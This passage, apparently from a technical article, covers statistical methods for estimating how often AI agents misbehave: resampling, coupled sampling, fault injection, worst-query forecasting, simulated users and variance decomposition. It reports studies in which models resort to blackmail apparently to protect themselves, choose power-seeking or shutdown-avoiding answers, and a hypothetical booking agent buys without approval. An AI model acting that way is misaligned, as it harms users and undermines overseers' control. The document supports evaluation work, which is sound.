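| 2 | 0.662 | 0.745 | 12% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.304 | 0.629 | 9% | 19% |

Two runs of GPT-5 on the same Level 3 question disagree about twice as often as two runs of GPT-4o, although Mustahsan and colleagues conclude from the Level 3 figures that GPT-5 is much more consistent. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of these questions correctly, so its results hardly varied, and most of that variation came from luck. GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly. Luck affected its results more often, but the questions also differed far more in how hard they were for it, which raised the ICC. The disagreement between runs is the more direct measure of how erratic an agent is.

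The opposite happened on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. On a sample of 50 questions, ICCs for eight agents ranged from 0.496 (GPT-5) to 0.735 (GPT-4o with search). GPT-5's runs on the same question disagreed more often than GPT-4o's, but this explains less than half of the gap. If they had disagreed only as often as GPT-4o's, GPT-5's ICC would still have been about 0.58, because its success rate varied less across questions.

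ICCs are also too high when there are few runs per task. GPT-4o's ICC for Level 3 was 0.428 with two runs per question and 0.304 with 64. The method estimates the variance between tasks from each task's average result, but an average of *m* runs still has chance variation, with variance σ_w²/*m*. Subtracting σ_w²/*m* from the estimate removes most of the bias. Without this correction, Mustahsan and colleagues found that ICCs stabilized after 8 to 16 runs per task on the two easier levels and about 32 on the hardest.

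### Resampling from a recorded point

Resampling starts from an existing trajectory. The tester picks a point in it, restores everything the agent had seen by then, and has the agent choose its next action many times with different seeds. If each run stops after that action, the environment has not yet responded, so all the variation comes from the agent (provided that the servers running the model count as part of it). If each run continues to the end, the tools' later responses vary too. The resulting rate is conditional on the trajectory up to the chosen point and combines the agent's randomness with the environment's.

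Studying rare behaviour takes much less compute with resampling. Only 2% of the booking agent's runs include a time-out, so restarting from a time-out produces unapproved purchases 50 times as often as full runs do.

The estimated probability of an action depends on where the tester restarts the run. The chance of an unapproved purchase might be 0.1% at the start of a run, 5% just after a time-out, and 60% once the agent has written that the user needs a ticket today. By restarting at successive points, a tester can find where the decision happens. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this within the written reasoning of four models, where no tools intervene, using a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. For each model, they took 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail and restarted 100 times from each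 sentence. Sentences in which the model formed a plan affected the outcome more than sentences about self-preservation, which hardly affected it. Because every original trace ended in blackmail, the experiment helps to locate the decision but doesn't measure how often blackmail occurs in ordinary runs.

Resampling many times gives a precise rate for a few points, but a tester can cover many points by taking one sample from each. Macar and colleagues did this in a second experiment, where a model decided whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 reasoning traces for each version of a résumé, restarted once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences to estimate their average effect. Williams and colleagues also took one new response per conversation for their forecasts, and found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with several turns.

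Editing a recorded trajectory before restarting is riskier, because the agent may react differently to words it would not have written. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context had little effect. When they resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, the effect was much larger, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped altogether. A tester who relied on handwritten edits would have underestimated how much expressing doubt changes the agent's behavior.

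### Comparing two agents with the same random numbers

An airline considering a new version of its booking agent mainly wants to know the difference between the old and new rates. If it measures the two rates separately, random variation in both measurements adds noise to the difference. Coupled sampling reduces this noise by using the same random draws for both versions.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampler that draws a random number for each candidate token, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. The two models being compared receive the same random numbers, in practice by running with the same seed. If they give identical probabilities, they choose identical tokens. This method changes which of the models' outputs are paired for comparison,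 but not how often each model produces a given output.

Let *X* be 1 if the old version shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let *Y* be the same for the new version. From a given starting point,

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{coupled}}(X-Y) = \operatorname{Var}_{\text{separate}}(X-Y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

where the covariance measures how far the two versions tend to show the behaviour on the same random numbers. Suppose that after a time-out each version makes a single choice between asking and buying, and that the old version buys 5% of the time and the new one 3%. With separate random numbers, the variance of the difference is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0766. With shared numbers, the old version buys whenever the new one does, and they differ only 2% of the time, so the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Estimating the difference with a standard error of one percentage point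 would take 766 pairs of separate samples but only 196 coupled pairs.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues needed 40% fewer samples with coupling when they compared two small Llama models on multiple-choice computer science questions. The reduction reached 75% for very similar models, but there was none for very different ones. Coupling requires control of the sampler and models that share a token vocabulary. It can also be unsuitable when a judge picks the better of two answers, because it can change how often each model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct an example with three models in which coupling changes which one ranks first.

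They tested language models' answers rather than agents that use tools. The saving would probably shrink over a long run, because after two agents receive different tool responses, the same random numbers apply to different choices. Coupling therefore seems best suited to comparing two agents' next actions from the same recorded point.

If the tester can read the models' token probabilities, a comparison needs no sampling at all. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, calculate how likely each agent would have been to take the actions in a recorded trajectory. For agents *A* and *B* in the same environment, the environment's terms in the trajectory formula cancel, which leaves

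$$\frac{P_A(\text{trajectory})}{P_B(\text{trajectory})} = \prod_i \frac{P_A(A_i \mid H_{i-1})}{P_B(A_i \mid H_{i-1})}$$

They turned these probabilities into a measure of distance between agents and checked it by running eight models on household tasks in a text-based environment. The distances ranked the pairs of models in nearly the same order as the differences measured from actual runs, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but typically overstated those differences by a factor of 7.5. The method can therefore flag that a new version behaves unusually, but it doesn't give a rate of misbehaviour. It also gives no information about situations that the new version would reach but the recorded agents never did.

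### Why reruns can mislead

Rerunning a task measures the agent's randomness and the environment's together, because each run samples both the agent's actions and the environment's responses again. If the booking agent buys without asking in one run but not in the next, it may have responded differently to the same time-out, or the second run may not have had a time-out.

Trajectories can help separate agent randomness from environment randomness, since they show whether two runs first differ in the agent's text or in a tool's response. With DeepSWE-preview and the simpler scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues found that the median first difference came at the fifth token, and at the 56th when the temperature was 0. The fifth token is almost certainly too early for any tool to have responded, so those differences began with the agent. In one pair of runs by another model at temperature 0, the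 texts matched until one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the problem. But the first difference doesn't show how much the tools contributed later.

The figures from Mustahsan and colleagues probably include a lot of environment randomness. Their agents searched the live web, and any run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as a wrong answer, so a slow search service could make an agent look erratic. Mustahsan and colleagues list tools, environments and scoring among the sources of variation between runs, but describe that variation as the agent's inconsistency.

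An environment that doesn't reset properly causes a different error. If one run of the booking agent buys the last cheap seat, the next run finds a higher fare, so results depend on a run's place in the sequence. Testers can check for this by saving a copy of the starting state before every run and comparing early runs with late ones.

Even after a perfect reset, live tools may respond differently to the same request. The logs then show identical calls with different results, and runs close together in time may agree more than runs on different days. Replaying recorded responses solves this only while the agent makes calls that are in the recording. Similarly, as Chong and colleagues point out, a fixed script of user messages stops making sense when the agent departs from the conversation it was written for. Testers therefore usually have a language model play the user, which adds its own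 randomness.

After a restart, the tester often can't use the real tools, because an unreleased agent might do damage with them. Williams and colleagues had a language model simulate tool responses for coding agents, using about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI staff. They then showed another model a real continuation and a simulated one and asked which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the second model would choose it 50% of the time. The second model chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls and read-only access to network services.

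That result is encouraging, but a simulation that passes as real to another model might still differ in a detail that changes what the agent does. A stronger check is to rerun the original agent on its own records, as Williams and colleagues did for their chat forecasts. GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour with the simulated coding tools were similar to its real rates.

The last error is to treat many samples from one starting point as evidence about many situations. If the booking agent buys without asking in 50 of 1,000 restarts from one time-out, the tester knows the rate for that time-out to within about 1.4 percentage points. The rate after a different time-out, with another customer and another fare, could be far higher or lower. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls variation between repeated answers "prediction noise" and variation from the choice of questions "data noise",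 and notes that rerunning a fixed set of questions can't measure the second directly. With *n* starting points and *m* runs from each, the variance of the average is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}$$

More runs per point reduce only the second term, so treating repeated runs as independent trials can understate the margin of error. GPT-4o succeeded in 6.6% of its runs on GAIA Level 3, with 64 runs on each of 26 questions. Treating these as 1,664 independent trials would give a margin of error of ±1.2 points. Mustahsan and colleagues report ±5.6 points, which is about what one would expect from the differences between the 26 questions.

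A fixed number of runs is therefore better spread over many starting points. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that if the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. A forecaster should still take at least two samples from each starting point. Suppose an agent is restarted once from each of 100 time-outs and makes a purchase in five of those runs. Every time-out could carry a 5% risk, or five of them could contain a trigger that always causes a purchase. If the agent is restarted twice from each time-out, a trigger would lead to purchases in both runs at five time-outs, while an even 5% risk would usually not lead to two purchases at any of them.

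## Measuring how often each situation arises and what it changes

Restarting the booking agent from a time-out shows how often it then buys without asking, but the airline's risk also depends on how often time-outs happen. If *e*(*s*) is the exposure rate of situation *s*, and *c*(*s*) is the conditional rate of the target behaviour in that situation, then

$$P(\text{behaviour}) = \sum_s e(s)\,c(s)$$

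The formula is exact if every run belongs to exactly one situation. The list therefore needs an entry for runs in which nothing unusual happens, and a rule for runs that fit two entries, such as counting each run under the first situation it meets. Suppose the airline sorts the logs of 10,000 runs in this way:

| Situation | Runs | Exposure rate | Unapproved purchases | Conditional rate | Product |
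|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search times out | 200 | 2% | 10 | 5% | 0.10% |
| Fare changes before payment | 100 | 1% | 2 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Customer's approval is vague | 1,000 | 10% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| None of these | 8,700 | 87% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The products add up to 0.15%. The last row has no purchases in 8,700 runs, but that is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 8,700. Ordinary runs could therefore add another 0.03 percentage points, as much as vague approvals do.

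Sorting the runs shows that two-thirds of the purchases follow time-outs, but it doesn't make the total more precise. The airline would have got the same 15 in 10,000 by counting purchases. Precision improves only when the two rates come from different data. With 200 time-outs, the standard error of the exposure rate is about 7% of its value. The conditional rate depends on only ten purchases, so its standard error is about 31% of its value. For independent estimates, these relative errors combine roughly as

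$$\left(\frac{\text{SE}(ec)}{ec}\right)^2 \approx \left(\frac{\text{SE}(e)}{e}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\text{SE}(c)}{c}\right)^2$$

which gives 32% for the product. If a tester causes 4,000 time-outs on purpose and the agent makes 200 purchases, the error in the conditional rate drops to about 7% and the error in the product to about 10%.

If a situation appears in the logs, the conditional rate is therefore usually the weaker estimate. Otherwise, the exposure rate is weaker, and testing can't improve it. A tester can send the agent a corrupted fare at any time, but that doesn't show how often corrupted fares occur in real use.

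### Exposure in car safety

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, rates each hazardous event on severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure describes how often the car is in conditions where the hazard could injure someone, and runs from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible for the driver to control). Together, the ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. An event rated S3, E4 and C3 gets level D, and each step down on any scale lowers the result by one level. A fatal hazard that no driver could control therefore gets only level A if its exposure is E1.

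The three ratings determine how strict the requirements on a part must be, not how likely the part is to fail. The same reasoning can turn an agent's exposure rate into a limit on its conditional rate. If the airline accepts one unapproved purchase after a time-out per 10,000 runs, and 2% of runs have a time-out, the conditional rate must stay below 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.5%. The measured 5% is ten times that limit. Severity would correspond to the cost of an unwanted ticket, and controllability to the customer's chance of cancelling it in time.

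The consultancy Kugler Maag describes two ways to rate exposure. If a fault matters only when a particular situation arises, such as an airbag that fails in a collision, engineers count how often that situation arises. If a fault has an immediate effect, such as headlights that go out during night driving, they use the share of operating time spent in the situation. A forecaster can count time-outs, but should measure the share of time that a price feed shows yesterday's fares. A six-hour outage of this kind is only one event, but it takes up 0.8% of a 30-day month and may cover a larger share of the month's bookings if it falls on a busy day.

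The ISO ratings are coarse and depend partly on judgement, so two manufacturers can rate the same event differently. They help engineers decide which hazards need the most work, but a forecaster couldn't put them into the formula because they aren't probabilities.

### Exposure rates from logs

An exposure rate per tool call can be very different from one per run. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tests agents by adding faults with probability λ at each eligible tool step, and notes that longer tasks are more likely to meet at least one. If the faults are independent, a run with *k* calls meets at least one with probability

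$$1 - (1-\lambda)^k$$

If each search has a 0.5% chance of timing out, a booking agent that makes four searches per run has at least one time-out in 2% of runs. A new version that makes 20 searches has at least one in 9.5% of runs, although the search tool hasn't changed. The forecaster can reuse the rate per call, but has to count the new agent's calls in tests. These figures assume that searches time out independently. If a broken service makes all the searches in a run fail together, the true rate is lower, and could be as low as 0.5% of runs.

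Logs also cover only past use, and often only part of it. For their chat forecasts, Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so their exposure rates apply only to the remaining traffic. They sampled conversations from a long period but later found that this may have been a mistake, because rates of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of that variation, but the finding suggests recent logs are a better guide.

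Old logs can still be useful. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They suspect that their largest errors for GPT-5.4 came from sampling software that differed from the software in real use, a problem they have since corrected. If so, the conditional rate was the less accurate estimate in those cases, even though they could collect as many samples as they wanted, because every sample came from the mismatched software.

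### Conditional rates from injected faults

Testers can create rare situations with a fault injector, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. The injector in *ReliabilityBench* (2026) draws a random number at each tool call to decide whether a fault occurs and which one. If so, it either returns an error message without calling the tool or calls the tool and alters the response.

Mazumder and Lia (2026) combine fault injection with replay in *AgentCheck*. They run the agent once with its real tools, record every response, and run it again with a fault added. In the second run, calls that match the recording get the recorded response, and once the agent departs from the recording, its calls go to the real tools. They tested five agents on 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were silent, with the agent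 confidently using wrong data instead of crashing. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the success rate after time-outs from as little as 30% to 100%. With out-of-date data, the same agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whatever remedy they tried.

Agents handle out-of-date data badly, and an airline's fault records won't show how often it occurs, because the tool reports no error. The airline could estimate this exposure rate by randomly sampling fares from its logs and checking each against the price on sale when it was logged.

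A fault's effect on the overall average score is the drop it causes multiplied by its exposure rate, the share of real runs it affects. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), faults in the connection between agents and tools cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most of these faults were permanent, so retrying would not have helped. If such faults affected 2% of real runs, and the affected runs averaged 3.23, the overall average would fall only to 7.98. The experiment also compared two sizes of the same model, and the larger one did not keep a larger share of its score. The software around the model did make a difference, which suggests that error handling matters more than size, but two models from one family are weak evidence for this.

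An injected fault may also differ from a real one in its timing. If most real time-outs happen on holiday weekends, when seats are selling out and customers say they need a ticket today, an agent might be far more likely to buy without asking than it would be after a time-out that a tester adds to an ordinary Tuesday booking. Testers can account for this by separating time-outs in busy periods from those in quiet periods, measuring the exposure rate for each from the logs, and recreating both kinds in tests. This doesn't help if the artificial fault itself makes the agent suspect a test, a problem that a later section covers.

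### Changing the environment while the agent stays the same

Some features of the environment affect the agent without being faults, and a tester can measure the effect of each by changing it alone. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes such an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve problems by typing commands into a computer. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's engineers noticed that their scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Their system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, whereas the leaderboard's system let tasks exceed them briefly.

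They then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict limits to none, with the same Claude model, the same surrounding software and the same tasks. Three of the settings show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About 2 points, within noise (*p* = 0.40) |
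| None | 0.5% | 6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mainly prevented crashes. Success rose little, if at all, because most of the runs that had crashed were not on their way to a correct solution. In the terms of the formula, the exposure rate of crashes fell by more than half, but the agent's chance of success in the affected runs was low either way. (A *p* value of 0.40 doesn't rule out a real gain of a point or two.)

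Beyond that level, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. The rest must have come from runs that would not have counted as infrastructure errors even with less memory. With more memory, the agent could install large software packages and run demanding tests, so it solved problems it couldn't solve before. A forecaster who sorted runs into "crashed" and "did not crash" and assumed a fixed success rate within each group would have missed more than half of this gain.

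The size of the effect depends on the tasks. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic measured how often agents succeeded, but the same design would also work for measuring how often they make unapproved purchases. The experiment gives the rate of the outcome at each setting, and a forecast also requires the share of real runs that happen at each setting.

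Testers can only vary the features they think of. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents would choose Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, when the instructions named no provider. The test account was called "azureuser", so "azure" appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, but the testers couldn't tell whether that was its usual preference or an effect of the file paths. They also saw agents skip login checks and simplify error handling in folders with names like "test" or "demo", which suggests that a folder's name can change the behaviour a safety tester wants to measure. Microsoft gives no rates for these effects, so their size is unclear. It recommends using neutral names, matching the test machine to the users' machines, and recording the operating system and software versions with every result.

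### Forecasting the riskiest situations

A short list of situations isn't enough when every user message is different. Jones and colleagues in effect treat each query as its own situation. They define a conditional rate for each query *x*, the elicitation probability *p*(*x*), as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour. This probability is very low for most queries but much higher for a few, and their method estimates how high it gets in a large deployment.

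Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds:

$$P\big(p(x) \ge Q(n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}$$

*Q*(100,000) is then a forecast of the "worst-query risk" among 100,000 queries, meaning the highest elicitation probability of any of them. With 1,000 test queries, a forecaster can estimate *Q*(100) directly but has to extrapolate to *Q*(100,000). Jones and colleagues first turn each probability into a score,

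$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate, but the score has no limits. A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, 0.5 becomes 0.37 and 0.9 becomes 2.25. If *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then among the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

which is a straight line with a negative slope *a*. The forecaster takes the ten highest scores from *m* test queries and estimates *S* for each from its rank, so that the highest score has a share of about 1/*m* above it, the second highest about 2/*m*, and so on. An ordinary least-squares fit to these ten points gives *a* and *b*. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives

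$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

(Jones and colleagues print log *n* − *b* in this step, which appears to be a slip, since it doesn't follow from their line.)

Suppose a tester restarts the booking agent many times from each of 1,000 recorded time-outs. The chance of an unapproved purchase is above 0.1% after one time-out in 100, and above 1% after one in 1,000. Between these two points, −log *p* shrinks by a third, where *p* is the chance exceeded after one time-out in *n*. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in *n*, the chance will be above 4.6% after one time-out in 10,000 and above 13% after one in 100,000.

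The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three forms. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of *S* is approximately linear at high scores. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument for expecting this form. They loosely compare drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest one to training a model for longer, where the logarithm of the error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used.

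Jones and colleagues' main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and checked the forecasts on sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. As a baseline, they assumed that −log *p* is log-normal by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

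The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, against 2.4 for the log-normal baseline. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is an important advantage because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence.

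In a second experiment, which came closer to agent behaviour, Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. However, a model's answers may be a poor guide to what it does when it has tools.

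Applying the method to agents with tools would also take much more computation, because the chance of an unapproved purchase depends on a series of actions and testers have to estimate it by sampling. Measuring a probability of 0.1% takes thousands of restarts from each time-out. Jones and colleagues suggest that testers stop sampling early from queries that are unlikely to produce one of the ten highest scores, since only those scores matter.

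### When the test set lacks a rare kind of situation

Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when real queries come from a different distribution than the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the forecast can fail even when the distributions match. They extended the method to a reinforcement learning agent that has to cross a grid to reach a goal. Most grids had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. The risk score was the agent's expected regret, which is how far its result falls short of the best possible one on average.

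The test set had 96 grids and the deployment set had 1,920, all from the same distribution. When 0.15% of grids have traps, about 87% of test sets this size contain no grid with traps, while about 94% of deployment sets this size contain at least one. If the test set has no traps, a line through its ten highest scores describes only how the agent handles easy grids. The booking agent could have the same problem with corrupted fares. If they occur in 0.1% of runs, 100 recorded runs will probably contain none, and it would then be impossible to calculate from those runs what the agent would do with a corrupted fare.

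Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{true highest score} \approx T + C - G$$

*T* is noise from the particular queries in the test set. With ten points and the usual way of assigning ranks, it tends to make forecasts too high, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. *C* comes from any bend in the line beyond the test data, and can be positive or negative. *G* is the error from a missing kind of situation, and always makes the forecast too low.

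They also used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. This forecast was also too low, for all 11 models they tested. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its highest risks follow the line. In the grid experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14 and lowered the agent's worst regret. They acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score might lower its score without becoming safer, so they recommend checking it with measurements not used in training. The training also needs examples of the rare situation, so it can't help with one that nobody has thought of. The grid agent is also far simpler than a booking agent, so they could calculate its regret exactly.

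### Simulated users and tools

Language models that play the user let testers run thousands of conversations cheaply, but they can distort estimates of how often each situation arises. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when people played the customer. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, and the highest rate was 77.8%.

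The simulated customers were more helpful than the real people. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained when the agent made a mistake. The agent therefore dealt with fewer incomplete requests and fewer annoyed customers than it would in real use.

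A difference in how often customers are vague can have a large effect on a forecast. Suppose the booking agent makes an unapproved purchase in 1% of runs with a vague customer and in 0.1% of other runs. If simulated customers are vague in 10% of runs, the overall rate is 0.19%. If real customers are vague in 30%, it is 0.37%, almost twice as high. The forecaster can correct this by taking the exposure rate from real logs and only the conditional rates from the simulation. This works if the agent reacts to a vague message from a simulator as it would to one from a person, which the forecaster can check on a small sample of real conversations.

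A fixed correction to the final score would be less reliable. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so the same correction wouldn't suit all of an airline's customers.

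Better instructions may not solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues told one simulator to imitate the human habits they had found. On 50 tasks, some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point scale, and the agent's success rates moved further from its success rates with people. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. Their human figures are also limited because the participants were playing customers and had no money at stake.

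A forecaster also can't use the agent's own model to calculate how likely each user message is. Oh and colleagues tried this on a customer-service benchmark where a second language model played the user. The agent's model gave the user messages clearly different probabilities than the second model did, and the gap would probably be larger with real customers.

Simulated tools can also be too helpful. If a simulated search tool always returns a tidy list of flights, the exposure rate for time-outs is zero, and the test will miss every purchase that an agent would make after a time-out. The tool simulator that Williams and colleagues used could reproduce service failures and lost connections from the original run, which they consider important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The simulator works less well when a new agent takes a very different path from the old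 one.

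## Dividing the variance between agent and environment

An overseer may ask how much of the uncertainty about an agent's behaviour comes from the agent and how much from its environment. This question has several correct answers, even for a forecaster who knows every probability exactly. Suppose a search tool develops a fault in 10% of the booking agent's runs. The agent buys without approval in 20% of the runs with a fault, and never otherwise. The probability of an unapproved purchase is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If *Y* is 1 for a run with such a purchase and 0 otherwise, the variance of *Y* is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The agent accounts for 8%, 45% or 82% of that variance, depending on how the forecaster divides it.

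### Separate effects and interaction

All three figures come from the law of total variance, which divides the variance of *Y* into a part that some other quantity *X* explains and a part that remains once *X* is known:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y \mid X]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)\big]$$

*E* stands for an average. The law follows from the average of *Y*² for a given *X*, which is Var(*Y* | *X*) + *E*[*Y* | *X*]². Averaging this over *X* and subtracting *E*[*Y*]² gives Var(*Y*). The average of the first term is the unexplained part. The average of the second term, minus *E*[*Y*]², is the variance of *E*[*Y* | *X*], because the average of *E*[*Y* | *X*] is *E*[*Y*].

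Let *X* be the fault. The chance of an unapproved purchase is 20% with a fault and zero without one, so the fault explains a variance of 0.2² × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0036, or 18% of the total.

Doing the same for the agent is harder because the agent only faces the choice when there is a fault. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, solve this by having each player draw an action in advance for every situation it could face. In 20% of runs the booking agent would draw "buy if there is a fault", and in the rest "ask if there is a fault". Given only the draw, the chance of an unapproved purchase is 10% after "buy" and zero after "ask". The agent's draw therefore explains a variance of 0.1² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0016, or 8% of the total.

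The remaining 0.0144, or 73%, is interaction, because a fault matters only if the agent has drawn "buy", and the draw matters only if there is a fault. The interaction belongs to neither side alone, so a forecaster who wants a two-way split needs a rule for assigning it. One rule is to follow the order of events. The fault comes first, so the environment gets 18% and the agent gets the other 82%. Taking the agent's draw first gives the agent 8% and the environment 92%, because the side that comes second receives the whole interaction. The Shapley method averages the results of the two orders.

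| Method | Environment | Agent | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate effects | 18% | 8% | 73% |
| Fault first | 18% | 82% | |
| Agent's draw first | 92% | 8% | |
| Average of the two orders | 55% | 45% | |

Engineers who study structural failures use the same quantities. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) distinguishes an input's main effect, which excludes interactions, from its total effect, which includes all of them. The total effects here are 92% for the environment and 82% for the agent. They add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

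Dividing the variance in the order of events makes the agent's share of the variance depend on whether the agent or the environment moves first, even when that has no effect on the risk. An agent might decide at the start of a run whether to skip the confirmation step, and skip it 20% of the time. The customer overpays only if the fare then rises before payment, which happens 10% of the time. The risk is still 2%, but because the agent now moves first, its share drops from 82% to 8%.

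### Why rare events are mostly interaction

Let *e* be the exposure rate and *c* the conditional rate, and suppose the behaviour never occurs outside the situation. The shares for separate effects are then

$$\text{environment} = \frac{c(1-e)}{1-ec}, \qquad \text{agent} = \frac{e(1-c)}{1-ec}, \qquad \text{interaction} = \frac{(1-e)(1-c)}{1-ec}$$

When both rates are small, the interaction's share of the variance is close to 1. The earlier booking agent has time-outs in 2% of runs and makes a purchase after 5% of those time-outs, so interaction makes up 93% of the variance. Learning that a time-out has occurred raises the forecast from 0.1% to 5%, but the outcome is still very uncertain. Predicting a purchase with certainty requires knowing both that a time-out occurred and that the agent decided to buy. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity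 analysis* (2021) shows a similar pattern for a system that fails when the sum of three random inputs passes a threshold. The interaction grew as failure became either very unlikely or nearly certain.

When the rates are small, the formulas make the environment's share roughly *c*, a property of the agent, and the agent's share roughly *e*, a property of the environment. An improvement can therefore move the shares in the wrong direction. If retraining halves the conditional rate in the fault example from 20% to 10%, the risk falls from 2% to 1%, but the agent's share of the variance rises from 8% to 9% by separate effects, and from 82% to 91% with the fault first. An overseer who watched only the agent's share would think the retraining had made the agent a bigger part of the problem.

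A forecaster should therefore report the two rates, 10% and 20%, instead of a share. An overseer can calculate the risk and any of the shares from these rates, but can't calculate either rate from a share alone. Dividing the variance adds little, because the variance of a yes-or-no event is *p*(1 − *p*), which depends only on *p*. Variance is more useful for outcomes measured in amounts, such as money lost, and for planning how many test runs to do.

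### Estimating the shares from tests

Agent evaluations rarely separate variance due to the agent from variance due to the environment. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) applies the law of total variance to agents that improve over time, but combines model sampling and environment randomness in a single noise term. Mustahsan and colleagues also do not quantify how much each source contributes.

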